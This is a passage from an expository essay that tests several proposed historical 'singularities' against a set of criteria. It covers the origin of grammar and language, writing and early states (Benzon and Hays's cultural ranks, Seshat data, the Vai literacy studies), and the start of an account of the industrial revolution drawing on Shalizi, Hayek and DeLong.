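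*R* = *bqφ*

If *R* is above 1, the fraction of the population that knows the word settles at 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is below 1, the word dies out. Since the shares add up to 1, a community cannot keep more than *bq* words in use.

If *b* = 2,000 and *q* = 0.1, the limit is 200 words. If all 400 events are worth talking about equally often, each signal has *R* = 200 × 1/400 = 0.5, and the whole vocabulary dies out. With syntax, a learner in the model picks up either the noun or the verb on any one occasion, which halves *b* for each. Each noun or verb then has *R* = 1,000 × 0.1 × 1/20 = 5, so four people in five know it, and about 71% of people know both words of a given sentence. The same learners could sustain up to 100 nouns and 100 verbs, enough for 10,000 sentences, which is five times the number of learning occasions each of them has.

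Now suppose that only 40 of the 400 events matter. The community needs 40 words with or without syntax. Each separate signal has *R* = 200/40 = 5, so 80% of people know it, compared with 71% who know both parts of the matching sentence. Syntax is a disadvantage here because a listener has to know two words to understand one message.

If *E* events matter, the fraction of people without syntax who lack the signal for any one of them is *E*/*bq*. With syntax, 40/*bq* lack the noun and 40/*bq* lack the verb. About 20/*bq* lack both and are counted twice, so about 60/*bq* lack at least one. Syntax therefore helps once more than about 60 of the 400 events are worth talking about, or somewhat more if grammatical words are harder to memorise. In general, each noun or verb must on average appear in more than three events that matter. Stumpf notes in *Language's place in nature* that people who talk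 only about lions and zebras running and sleeping gain nothing from grammar, since they need four words either way.

Plotkin and Nowak suggest that many animals may understand the world in terms of things and actions but have too little worth saying for grammar to be useful. They presume that grammar became useful to our ancestors because changes in their social life gave them more to talk about. If so, a gradual change in how people lived together changed the design of the code, which is the kind of explanation the organisational definition needs. However, the model compares two finished systems and does not show how people who used one signal per event would have begun to split their signals into nouns and verbs, or how long the change would have taken.

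### One mutation or several

The best-known theory of a sudden origin comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick. They hold that human syntax rests on one operation, called Merge, which takes two items and makes a set of them. Merge turns "the" and "book" into {the, book}, then combines that set with "bought" to make {bought, {the, book}}, and so on without limit. Berwick and Chomsky (2019) argue in *All or nothing* that there is no such thing as half of this operation, so it must have appeared in a single step. They limit this claim to Merge and accept that many steps came before it.

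In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky traced Merge to a single mutation. They argued that it first served private thought, so it would have helped the first person to have it, even with nobody to talk to, and that there was too little time for several mutations. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which they wrote with Bolhuis and Tattersall, reports that modern humans and Neanderthals differ in only about 100 protein-coding genes, most of them in areas unrelated to language, such as smell and immunity. But it describes the underlying theory as "far from being established".

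De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, granted all these assumptions and calculated their consequences. They assumed a population of at most about 15,000 breeding individuals and a window of about 100,000 years. The selection coefficient, *s*, measures the benefit of a mutation. Someone with the mutation leaves on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as someone without it, so *s* = 1 means twice as many.

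The calculation has two parts. One is the chance that a new mutation spreads from a single person to everybody instead of dying out by bad luck. In a population of this size, that chance is about 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)). The other is the chance that a mutation so useful turns up at all. Here the paper relies on a result in the statistics of extreme values, which implies that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution. With the value the authors chose for its one parameter, the share of helpful mutations with a benefit of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). Putting numbers into the two formulas gives:

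| Benefit *s* | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

The single-mutation theory is therefore weak because a mutation that doubled a person's offspring would almost never occur, although one that did occur would have an even chance of spreading through the whole population. The researchers also simulated adding up random improvements until the total benefit reached 1. This took several improvements, but not a great many, and almost every run included at least one with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. They conclude that language most likely emerged through a moderate number of medium-sized mutations.

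The figure of 30 is uncertain because it comes from a small set of data on viruses. Those data gave values between 37 and 53, which would make large mutations even rarer, but the authors rounded down in their opponents' favour. A more serious limitation is that the calculation is evidence only against a mutation with a very large benefit. If Merge helped its first owners a little and became more useful later as people found uses for it, one mutation might have been enough, but this would no longer explain a sudden leap in behaviour.

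The two sides also disagree less about the logic than the titles of their papers suggest. Martins and Boeckx argue in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019) that even if Merge cannot exist in partial form, a single mutation need not have produced it. Berwick and Chomsky reply that they never inferred the number of evolutionary steps from the simplicity of an operation, and that the dispute is about whether Merge itself had simpler forerunners.

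### The date of language and the gap that follows it

Genetics provides a latest possible date for the ability to use language. Every human population has full language, and the world's 7,000 or so languages have much in common. If the ability had arisen after the first lasting division among *Homo sapiens*, some groups would presumably lack it or have something different. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) therefore dated that division, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. They collected 15 genetic studies, published between 2007 and 2023, with estimates ranging from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. They used the medians of these estimates to arrive at a date of about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

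The reasoning assumes that the ability did not spread through interbreeding between groups that had already separated. It also does not show how much earlier the ability might have arisen.

Archaeologists occasionally find pigments, pierced shells and engraved patterns from before about 135,000 years ago, the latest date for the capacity for language, and some of these are the work of Neanderthals. Such things became routine among *Homo sapiens* from about 100,000 years ago, some 35,000 years, or more than a thousand generations, after that date. Miyagawa and colleagues think that language triggered the new behaviour by organising it and making it systematic. That is possible, but the delay needs some further explanation. The linguist Riny Huybregts has suggested that people at first used language only to think and began to speak it later. A number of archaeologists see no trigger and believe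 that modern behaviour developed piece by piece during the Middle Stone Age in Africa. Miyagawa and colleagues suggest as a compromise that language sped up changes already under way.

Other researchers put language much earlier. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue from linguistic, genetic and fossil evidence that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, and that it goes back at least to our common ancestor with them, about half a million years ago. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, argues that language evolved from older abilities over millions of years. *Dating the Origin of Language Using Phonemic Diversity* estimates the age of language from the variety of sounds in languages. It places language early in the history of our species and finds no support for a late origin around 50,000 years ago, though it treats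 its dates as minimum ages.

The estimates differ at least fivefold. This supports Templeton's remark that people living after a singularity may not know when it happened. It also means that nobody can say whether the origin of language was sudden.

### Dor's two transitions

Daniel Dor, who studies communication at Tel Aviv University, thinks researchers have been trying to date the wrong event. In *Communication for collaborative computation* (Dor, 2023), he argues that human evolution had two major transitions and that language was only the second.

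Apes learn from one another and can guess what others have in mind, but according to Dor each does all its thinking alone. Humans also work problems out together, which Dor calls "collaborative computation". They agree on a goal before a hunt, change the plan during it, and discuss afterwards what went wrong. This requires people to tell one another what to do with information as well as pass it on.

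Gestures came before language. When one person points, the other looks for the object and nods on finding it, or signals that nothing is there. A person teaching a knot slows the movement and breaks it into stages, and the learner asks to see one of them again. Dor calls such behaviour "mimesis", a term he takes from the psychologist Merlin Donald. Mimesis directs another person's senses, so it works only for things that both people can perceive.

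Language directs the imagination. The speaker supplies words, and the listener recalls memories that go with them and uses the grammar to combine these into a picture of something the listener has never experienced. Dor suggests how pointing might have led to language. Somebody points at an animal, but a tree blocks the companion's view. The gesture usually fails, but if the companion trusts the pointer and acts as though the animal were there, it has communicated something the companion had to imagine. Words, and later grammar, would then have developed because they made such attempts succeed more often.

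Dor dates the start of mimesis to early *Homo erectus*, up to two million years ago, and believes that human groups fully depended on it by half a million years ago. By then they were making complex tools, hunting large animals together and using fire. If those skills accumulated over generations, language did not start Tomasello's ratchet, though it must have sped up the process.

Much of this is speculation, as Dor says, since gestures leave no fossils. The supporting evidence comes from living humans and apes. Children point and mime before they speak, wild apes show no sign of pointing, and adults still teach knots by demonstrating with a rope instead of relying on instructions. If Dor is right, the two parts of the organisational definition appeared at different times in humans, with a new form of coordination emerging a million years or more before the new code. Language then let people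 coordinate around things that nobody present could see, including norms and beliefs about people in other places. Institutions probably could not develop before language, because their rules must cover people and occasions that cannot be pointed at.

### Brains and language

If language appeared as late as most researchers think, larger brains were not enough to produce it and the changes that came with it, though they may have been necessary. According to *On the Evolving Biology of Language*, *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, similar to a chimpanzee's, while *Homo erectus* had one of about 1,000 and made better stone tools. Most researchers date language well after that increase, which would mean that *Homo erectus* lived for a very long time with more than twice an ape's brain and no language.

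The flow of information through a brain may be a better thing to measure than size. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) study this flow in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* and identify five changes of design in the history of animals. They argue that control processes in the human brain can rearrange the flow to suit the task. They also raise a problem for any theory that begins with language, because language is very useful once everyone has it but of doubtful use to the first speaker. Their general answer is that natural selection favours a new design for ordinary reasons such as efficiency, and that new abilities become possible as a by-product. Once people had language, it could have led to new ways of thinking.

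Dor stresses that culture also shaped the brain over many generations, because people who were better at pointing, learning and talking did better in groups that relied on those skills. De Boer and colleagues likewise favour an account in which genes and culture evolved together.

An experiment with children shows that people with modern brains can create a new code quickly. Bohn, Kachel and Tomasello (2019) asked children to convey meanings to a partner over a silent video call. Within 30 minutes, and without any genetic change, the children had invented gestures for objects, actions and even abstract ideas, had settled on shared uses for them, and were combining them with some grammatical structure. But the children already lived among speakers, so the experiment cannot show whether brains like theirs would have evolved if nobody had ever used a language.

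It is therefore possible to separate brain size from language to some extent, because the dates differ. Separating language from the brain's organisation is much harder, and perhaps impossible if each kept reshaping the other. (Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued over what the gap between humans and chimpanzees implies for machines, which belongs with the intelligence explosion.)

### The five questions

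1. *New carrier or code?* Yes. Speech was a new carrier for knowledge, and vocabulary and grammar together make up a new code. If Dor is right, people had been passing on skills by gesture long before.
2. *New coordination?* Yes, but perhaps not all at once. Joint planning may have begun with mimesis, while language extended it to absent people, future occasions and general rules.
3. *A jump in pace?* Unclear. Measured by symbolic objects in the ground, activity picks up around 100,000 years ago, tens of thousands of years after the latest likely date for the ability to use language. Nobody can measure how fast knowledge or customs changed among people who left few such objects.
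4. *Unforeseeable?* Yes, and more plainly than for the genetic code. An observer with perfect knowledge of *Homo erectus* might have worked out that grammar would pay once there was enough to talk about. The content of the laws and myths that speakers went on to invent is another matter, and *Homo erectus* could not have had the idea of either.
5. *More processing power in the single unit?* Over two million years, certainly, since brains more than doubled in size. Most of that growth came before the dates usually given for language, and early *Homo sapiens* already had brains about as large as ours. The brain's wiring may have changed at the same time as language, however, and skulls preserve little trace of it. On size alone, language suits the organisational definition better than the genetic code does.

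## Writing, calculation and the early state

Writing is about 5,000 years old and arrived long after human brains had reached their present size. Early states left traces of how they used it. Writing is also central to the theory that William Benzon and David Hays developed in the 1980s and 1990s, the fullest account of singularities as changes in how a culture thinks and organises itself. Hays had led research on machine translation at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Benzon joined Hays's research group at Buffalo in 1974 as a graduate student in English, according to Benzon's *Hays Tradition*.

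*Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017), an essay on Benzon's blog, quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and applies it to history. People in the ninth century could not have imagined a steam locomotive, and people in the nineteenth could not have imagined the internet. Benzon concludes that singularities are nothing new, have no sharp boundaries and are easiest to see in retrospect. On this theory, a culture's tools for handling abstract ideas change at each singularity.

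### The four ranks

Benzon and Hays took their scheme from the music historian Walter Wiora, who divided the history of music into four ages. Much else in culture seemed to them to fall into the same periods, and they called the four levels "ranks":

| Rank | Kind of thinking | Mechanism | Medium | Emerged (very roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstraction | Metaphor | Speech | 50,000 years ago |
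| 2 | Rationalisation | Metalingual definition | Writing | 5,000 years ago |
| 3 | Theory | Algorithm | Calculation | 500 years ago |
| 4 | Model | Control | Computation | 50 years ago |

(The shrinking intervals invite extrapolation, which belongs with forecasting.)

Metaphor lets people understand something they cannot see in terms of something they can, as when they speak of time running out. Metalingual definition uses words to fix the meaning of other words. People can define a word aloud, but writing preserves the definition so that readers can compare it with others. Benzon and Hays's main example is Aristotle, who presented his philosophy as an analysis of nature. They think he was reconstructing the concepts people before him had used.

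An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that gives the right answer whoever carries it out. Long multiplication is one, and it works for numbers of any length because Arabic numerals have a zero and show a digit's value by its place. To explain how this notation led to rank 3, Benzon's *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (2026) quotes the 1990 paper that set out the theory. Indian mathematicians had the abstract procedure but took little interest in machinery, while northern Europeans had mills and clocks but lacked the abstraction. When the procedure and the machinery came together in Europe, people could begin to think of the universe as a great machine that obeyed calculable laws. China had clockwork in the eleventh century, but people there never came to think of the universe in this way.

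At rank 4, people treat theories as models that they can build, run and exchange for others. Control, in the programmer's sense, determines which procedure runs next. Benzon and Hays contrast older scientists, who looked for the one true theory of nature, with modern ones, who can consider a dozen. The tools of thought at each rank become the subject matter of the next. In their words, "The new thinker can think about what the old thinker thought with." The idea comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who applied it to children's development as well as to the history of science.

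Benzon ranks a culture by the most complex kind of thinking that "a substantial fraction" of its population can use routinely, so a few gifted people cannot raise its rank by themselves. This fraction may, however, be no more than a governing elite. Writing matters because once a procedure is on paper, a school can teach ordinary pupils to do what only an exceptional person could do before. Reaching a rank therefore takes teachers and a curriculum, and presumably also jobs in which people use what they have learned.

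The spread can take centuries. *Cultural Ranks Revisited* (2026), ChatGPT's summary of a discussion with Benzon, gives the American Constitution as an example. Its design depends on officials who can separate their own interests from those of their office. There were not enough such people until the nineteenth century, when a bureaucratic middle class had to make that distinction every day at work.

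The theory needs institutions but explains little about them. Benzon (2023), in *Lecture Three*, concedes that the 1990 paper does not discuss the social mechanisms that support the cognitive ones. Benzon (2014), in a guide to the theory, adds that most of the work describes the ranks without explaining how one gave way to the next. The abstract of Benzon and Hays (2006), in *The evolution of cognition*, a reprint of the 1990 paper, places the first rationalisation in ancient Greece. Writing was more than two thousand years old by then, so something else must also have been needed.

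### Size first, then records

Early states had practical uses for writing long before anyone wrote philosophy. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for the order in which societies grew larger and improved their records. They used Seshat, a database that codes historical and archaeological knowledge about past societies by century. Their sample contains 414 observations of 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions, and runs from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised.

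Peter Turchin and colleagues had already condensed 51 variables in this sample into nine: a polity's population, its capital's population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of variables that differs most across cases, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for 77% of the variation, and all nine variables had large positive weights on it. Turchin's team therefore concluded that societies differ mainly along one dimension of complexity.

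Shin and colleagues pointed out that a dominant first component can hide a pattern. If *x* rises steadily and *y* = sin(2*x*), the method can attribute 98% of the variation to the first component, even though *x* determines *y* exactly. They therefore examined the second component, which accounts for 6% of the variation in Seshat. Writing (0.31), money (0.28) and texts (0.24) have the largest positive weights on it, while territory (−0.35), the capital's population (−0.27) and total population (−0.25) have the largest negative ones. A polity with a high second score has more writing and money than expected for its size.

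As the first score rises, the average second score falls, then rises, then falls again:

| First score | What grows faster | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2.5 | Population and territory | Upper Egypt around 3600 BC and Iceland around AD 1000, both near the upper limit |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Writing, texts and money | Susiana, in what is now Iran, around 3000 BC, near the upper limit |
| Above −0.5 | Population and territory again | Japan's Kansai region from about AD 500 |

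Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They argue that institutions depend on knowing how people have behaved, such as who has paid and who still owes. In a village everybody remembers this, but as a population grows the knowledge becomes harder to recover, so whoever runs the institutions has a reason to improve the records. Better records then allow the polity to grow further.

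The Kansai region illustrates the sequence. Its first score rose from −0.57 around AD 400 to 0.20 a century later and 1.64 by 600. Over those two centuries, the dominant clan greatly expanded its territory, and the region's rulers prepared to register commoners and control them directly. By 600, the region was acquiring a national treasury, a formal law code, and a script and fiscal policies based on the Chinese model.

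In the Americas, most societies in the sample never reached the first threshold. Cahokia, near present-day St Louis, came closest around 1200, with a score of −2.57. Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept these societies small. They think it is a mistake to ask why indigenous North Americans did not invent writing, because their societies never grew large enough to need it. The exception is the Incas, whose region had passed the second threshold by 1500 with a very low second score of −2.26. They had llamas, and they kept records on knotted cords called *quipu*. An expanding state evidently needs some way of keeping accounts, but it doesn't have to be a script.

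The pattern is weaker evidence than the word "threshold" suggests. The second component is constructed to be uncorrelated with the first, so if its average varies with the first at all, it has to bend somewhere. The interesting finding is where it bends and which variables are responsible. Shin and colleagues read their graphs largely by eye and describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers". The sample omits the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. The graphs also do not show that record-keeping caused later growth, since competition between states could have favored both. Other research offers limited independent support. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and theoretical work on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

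Still, people first lived together in larger numbers, and writing spread once they had a use for it. Plotkin and Nowak suggested a similar order for grammar.

### Literacy without schools

Benzon and Hays also claim that writing changes how people think. Comparing readers with non-readers is a poor test of this, because nearly everyone who can read learned at school, so the comparison mixes the effects of literacy with those of schooling. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield, for example, found that Wolof children in Senegal who went to school sorted objects more flexibly than those who did not, and explained their choices better. She attributed this to written language, though the pupils had also been learning many other things.

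The Vai of north-western Liberia offered a way to separate literacy from schooling. They had invented a script for their own language about 150 years before the study and passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25% of Vai men could use it. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018), a review of their later book, dates the wider fieldwork to 1973–1978.

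The first tests included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those earlier researchers had used to infer the effects of writing. People with more years of schooling did better, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read.

The second set of tests bears directly on rank 2. If writing works through metalingual definition, literate people should be better at treating language as an object. Scribner and Cole asked people to define words, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, reason from a syllogism and distinguish a thing from its name. Vai literacy brought small gains on some of these tasks, including the grammar task, but no general improvement. Scores on the tasks were almost uncorrelated, so there was little sign of a single underlying ability that writing could strengthen.

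Scribner and Cole then changed their method, watching what people did with the script and designing tests around it. Vai readers wrote and received between one and forty letters a month, and a good letter begins by telling the recipient what it is about. When they taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, literate men gave much fuller instructions, both in person and in a dictated letter. These men also usually began by describing what kind of game it was.

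Another test was based on the difficulty of reading Vai. The script has a character for each syllable but does not mark tone or leave spaces between words, so readers say strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Experienced readers were better than everyone else at understanding recorded sentences broken into syllables, but had no advantage when the recording was broken into whole words.

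Reading and writing therefore affected only mental skills close to those that people practised, while school brought broader gains. Scribner and Cole suggest that school gives people a great deal of practice in treating a particular problem as one of a general class. Psychological tests require much the same skill, so the schooled group's results may partly reflect familiarity with tests. School as an institution thus affected individual minds more than the script did.

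This result undermines the simplest version of rank 2, in which learning to write gives people a new general ability to define and reason. It does not entirely refute Benzon and Hays, because their theory concerns whole cultures over many generations, and few Vai used their script for long arguments or technical study. Scribner and Cole also expected wider effects where people used literacy in more varied ways, and they warned against confusing writing's effects over history with its effects on one person.

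Writing can also change a society without changing how anyone thinks. Some Vai listed the gifts mourners brought to a funeral, because the family would have to return them, and one Muslim association governed itself by a constitution and by-laws written in the Vai script. A written list lets a group keep track of more obligations than its members can remember, even if most of them cannot read it.

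### The objection to ranking cultures

Many anthropologists would object to the word "rank" before considering any of this evidence. Scribner and Cole describe the usual contrast between oral and literate thought as a modern version of the old division between primitive and civilised minds. They note that psychologists often describe children as progressing from concrete to abstract thinking. Psychologists who find the same contrast between cultures then treat adults who cannot read as if their mental development had stopped. Scribner and Cole add that the evidence usually comes from a few tests that favour people who have been to school, and that adults in traditional societies clearly reason abstractly, for instance when they argue over a dispute or consider a hypothetical case. On every test in the Vai study, some people who could not read scored as high as those who could.

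Benzon and Hays are open to this criticism. Their theory borrows from Piaget's account of childhood, and Benzon's guide calls rank 1 societies "primitive". *Redefining the Coming Singularity* cites research by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg to support the view that preliterate people have less sophisticated moral concepts. It also infers what the earliest preliterate societies were like from peoples whom anthropologists have studied recently, because the earliest societies left only bones and artefacts. But the recently studied peoples have as long a history as anyone else.

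The best reply is that ranks should describe a culture's tools, not the quality of its people's minds. Levinson (2023) writes of "cognitive artifacts", such as calculating devices and writing, which work so closely with the mind that they act like a prosthesis for the brain. Some cultures have many more of these than others, but this is a difference in equipment, like having or not having horses. Benzon can accept most of this. The ranks are cumulative, so a physicist still uses metaphor, and the guide denies that present-day people are at the apex of human development or that further progress is inevitable.

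However, if the difference lies in the equipment, as the reply holds, then "rank 2 thinking" names what people can do with written records and suitable training, and the theory loses much of its psychological content. It is also less obvious that the equipment must appear in a fixed order. The Incas governed a large state without a script, while the Vai used theirs mostly for letters and lists.

### Benzon's prediction about machines

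In *Redefining the Coming Singularity*, Benzon also used the ranks to make a forecast. Superintelligent computers, the essay says, would not appear "in the foreseeable future, if ever". Nobody understood intelligence well enough to program it directly, so a machine would have to learn for itself, beginning with what an infant sees and touches. It would then have to work through all four ranks in order, as people do during their education, and finally reach a fifth, because the people building it already thought at rank 4. Speed would not help, since a machine that did Aristotle's physics extremely fast would never arrive at Newton's. (Vinge had made a similar point about a dog's mind.)

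The language models of 2026 instead trained on a vast stock of text that already contained Aristotle, Newton and quantum mechanics. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025) calls such models a cultural technology, which like writing and printing changes how people pass on what they know. This explains how machines could avoid the climb that Benzon expected, since people had already made it and written down the results. The paper also calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval", which is harder to reconcile with their proofs of previously unproved theorems, results that belong with the intelligence explosion.

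Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher by hand, and thinks the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Machines reached advanced mathematics without first mastering what small children learn by handling things, which is roughly the reverse of what Benzon's argument implied.

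Benzon defined superintelligence as surpassing human intelligence "in a broad and fundamental way", and AI in 2026 has not clearly done so. The forecast has therefore not failed outright, though its main argument has failed. Even if models pass through the ranks in some form during training, as a defender might say, they do so within months, which gives no reason to think that superintelligence is far off. The requirement of a fifth rank can't be checked, because Benzon and Hays had never worked out what rank 5 would be, as Benzon admitted in 2026.

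Benzon's claim about the need for a medium is better supported. *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* observes that models become more effective when they write out intermediate steps, which gives them an external memory. People need paper for long arithmetic for the same reason. Benzon still expects a slow transition. *Brave New World* (2026) compares the arrival of the language model GPT-3 to Columbus's landfall in the Caribbean, with 30 years or more of exploration to follow.

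### The five questions

1. *New carrier or code?* Writing was certainly a new carrier, because it kept information outside anyone's memory. As a code it mostly represents speech, which is why Prokopenko and colleagues give it no threshold of its own. Place-value numerals have a better claim, since people calculate by following rules for the symbols themselves.
2. *New institutions?* Yes, and this is the first case with institutions in the full sense, such as courts, treasuries and schools. But chiefdoms had begun to bring villages under one ruler about 6,000 years ago, before there was writing.
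3. *A jump in pace?* In some places. Kansai changed very quickly between 400 and 600, partly by borrowing from China. The Seshat thresholds are points on a scale of complexity, so they do not show how fast societies moved along it. Miranda and Freeman, in *The two types of society*, found two broad clusters of societies in the same database, which might suggest a rapid passage between them. Shin and colleagues think such clustering is an artefact, probably because the records for different regions begin at different stages of development.
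4. *Unforeseeable?* Only in part. Large states with records came to resemble one another, so someone who had seen a few could have guessed the general form of the next. The meeting of Indian arithmetic and European machinery was much less predictable, if Benzon and Hays have the history right.
5. *More processing power in the single unit?* Not if the unit is the brain, which was no larger in a scribe than in a hunter. A person with numerals and something to write on can calculate far more than a person without them, so the answer changes if the tools count as part of the unit. With the brain as the unit, writing fits the organisational definition better than language or the genetic code does.

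## The industrial revolution, markets and bureaucracies

Human brains changed no more during the industrial revolution than when writing appeared, but historians of industry have figures for wages, prices and population. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who describes language models as a cultural technology, believes the industrial revolution was the singularity. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010), a short blog post he labels a "semi-crank pet notion", he identifies the singularity with the long nineteenth century and says it was "over by the close of 1918".

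### Shalizi's checklist

The post lists six things that people expect of a singularity and ticks off each one:

1. *Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably.* Shalizi adds that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it far.
2. *Human life changes in profound and disorienting ways.* The change reaches ecology, mentality and social organisation.
3. *Old limits of space and time disappear.* The post gives no examples, but railways and the telegraph are the obvious ones.
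4. *People embrace a fusion with machines.* This is the loosest fit. A mill hand who kept pace with a loom was not fused with it in the way that futurists have in mind when they write about brain implants.
5. *Vast, inhuman systems process information, communicate and control.* Shalizi names two, the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, whether public or private.
6. *Those systems keep expanding and draw in more of the world.* Shalizi speaks of a "drive" to expand, for want of a better word, because "agenda" and "purpose" would make the systems sound too human.

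Shalizi offers no data for any of this. The list also leaves out the superhuman intellect that Vinge thought essential. The fifth item instead describes systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". The argument depends on whether a market or an office really calculates anything.

### How prices and offices process information

The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained 65 years earlier what a market calculates. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) starts from the fact that the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Nobody could gather all these facts in time to use them. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for tin, the people who already use it need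 to know only that it has become more expensive, not why.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that mines sell 100 tonnes of tin a month at £10 a tonne to four firms, and that each firm knows the price at which it would give up tin:

| Buyer | Tonnes a month | Stops buying above | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 40 | £50 | None |
| Cannery | 30 | £30 | Glass jars |
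| Pewter maker | 20 | £20 | Brass |
| Toy maker | 10 | £12 | Lead |

A flood closes a mine that produced 30 tonnes. The firms still want 100 tonnes at £10, but there are only 70, so they bid against one another. Above £12 the toy maker switches to lead, which leaves buyers for 90 tonnes. At £18 the owner of a poor, idle mine finds it worth reopening and adds 20 tonnes. Supply and demand are then both 90 tonnes, and the price settles between £18 and £20. The toy maker's orders meanwhile push up the price of lead, so people who use lead begin to economise without hearing of the flood.

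There is no cheaper way to cover the loss, given what the buyers will pay. To find this solution, a planner would have needed every number in the table as well as the cost and capacity of the idle mine, and would have needed them all again after the next change. The toy maker needed only the price of tin and some knowledge of its own business. Hayek called the price system "a system of telecommunications" and thought this more than a metaphor, though he did not believe that real markets adjust perfectly. Prices also reflect only what people can pay, so a clinic with no money has no effect on the price of tin, however badly it needs solder.

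A bureaucracy simplifies by sorting things into categories. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, the economic historian Brad DeLong quotes a passage, drawing on the political scientist James Scott, that describes bureaucracies as turning a mass of disorganised local knowledge into abstract categories that rulers use to "see" their territory. Hayek had already pointed out that statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and that a decision may depend on those differences. For example, a tax register may list two fields as "arable, ten acres" although one of them floods every spring.

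In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell call markets, bureaucracies and democracies social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations between people. They write that these systems allow people to become what DeLong calls an "anthology intelligence", able to use a culture's accumulated knowledge in a coordinated way. The same systems can look monstrous to those with no power in them.

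However, prices and officials are ancient, and Hayek's account would apply just as well to a medieval grain market. Shalizi's argument therefore holds only if markets and bureaucracies reached much further in the nineteenth century than before, and if that expansion made a difference.

### DeLong's dates and figures

DeLong (2013) makes an economic version of the argument in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. DeLong observes that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background. From about 1750, changes in how people made and used things drove the rest of history. In DeLong's account, the first stage of this change, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns in which people are likely to go on living.

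DeLong does not think the process ended in 1918. The new world was still "only half-made" in 2013, when only 10% of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and only 5% in countries above $40,000.

DeLong's later book, *Slouching Towards Utopia*, puts the decisive break at about 1870. Strange Loop Canon's *Slouching Towards Utopia*, a review, gives the book's estimates of how long the world's technological capability took to double, which convert into yearly growth as follows:

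| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1500 | 2,000 years | 0.03% |
| 1500–1770 | 500 years | 0.14% |
| 1770–1870 | 150 years | 0.46% |
| After 1870 | 35 years | 2.0% |

(Robin Hanson's growth modes are a similar series, but they belong under forecasting.) Living standards rose even more slowly than technology. Another review, in The Overshoot, reports DeLong's figure of 0.005% a year from the beginning of agriculture until about 1870. That adds up to about 65% over 10,000 years. The gain was so small because better techniques mostly went into feeding more people. In *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, a Conversations with Tyler interview, DeLong said that growth of 2% a year had no precedent, even in the British industrial revolution.

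The table supports a single break in 1870 less strongly than DeLong's account does. Growth became about four times faster around 1870, but it had also become four times faster around 1500 and more than three times faster around 1770. The 1870 increase is by far the largest in percentage points, but proportionally it is similar to the earlier two.

DeLong's explanation is nevertheless organisational. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, he attributes the break to globalisation and two new institutions, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation. Strange Loop Canon's reviewer admires the book's learning but calls its narrative "flimsy". Because all three developments appeared together in about 1870, we cannot tell from their timing which of them mattered, or whether growth had already been creating demand for them.

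### Whether institutions came first

The best-known argument that institutions changed first concerns an earlier period. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that a ruler who can change the rules at will cannot make a believable promise, and that people invest less when they fear confiscation. In 1617, for instance, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders had to wait until 1628.

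In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament, which represented the owners of wealth, set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one such loan formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's permission.

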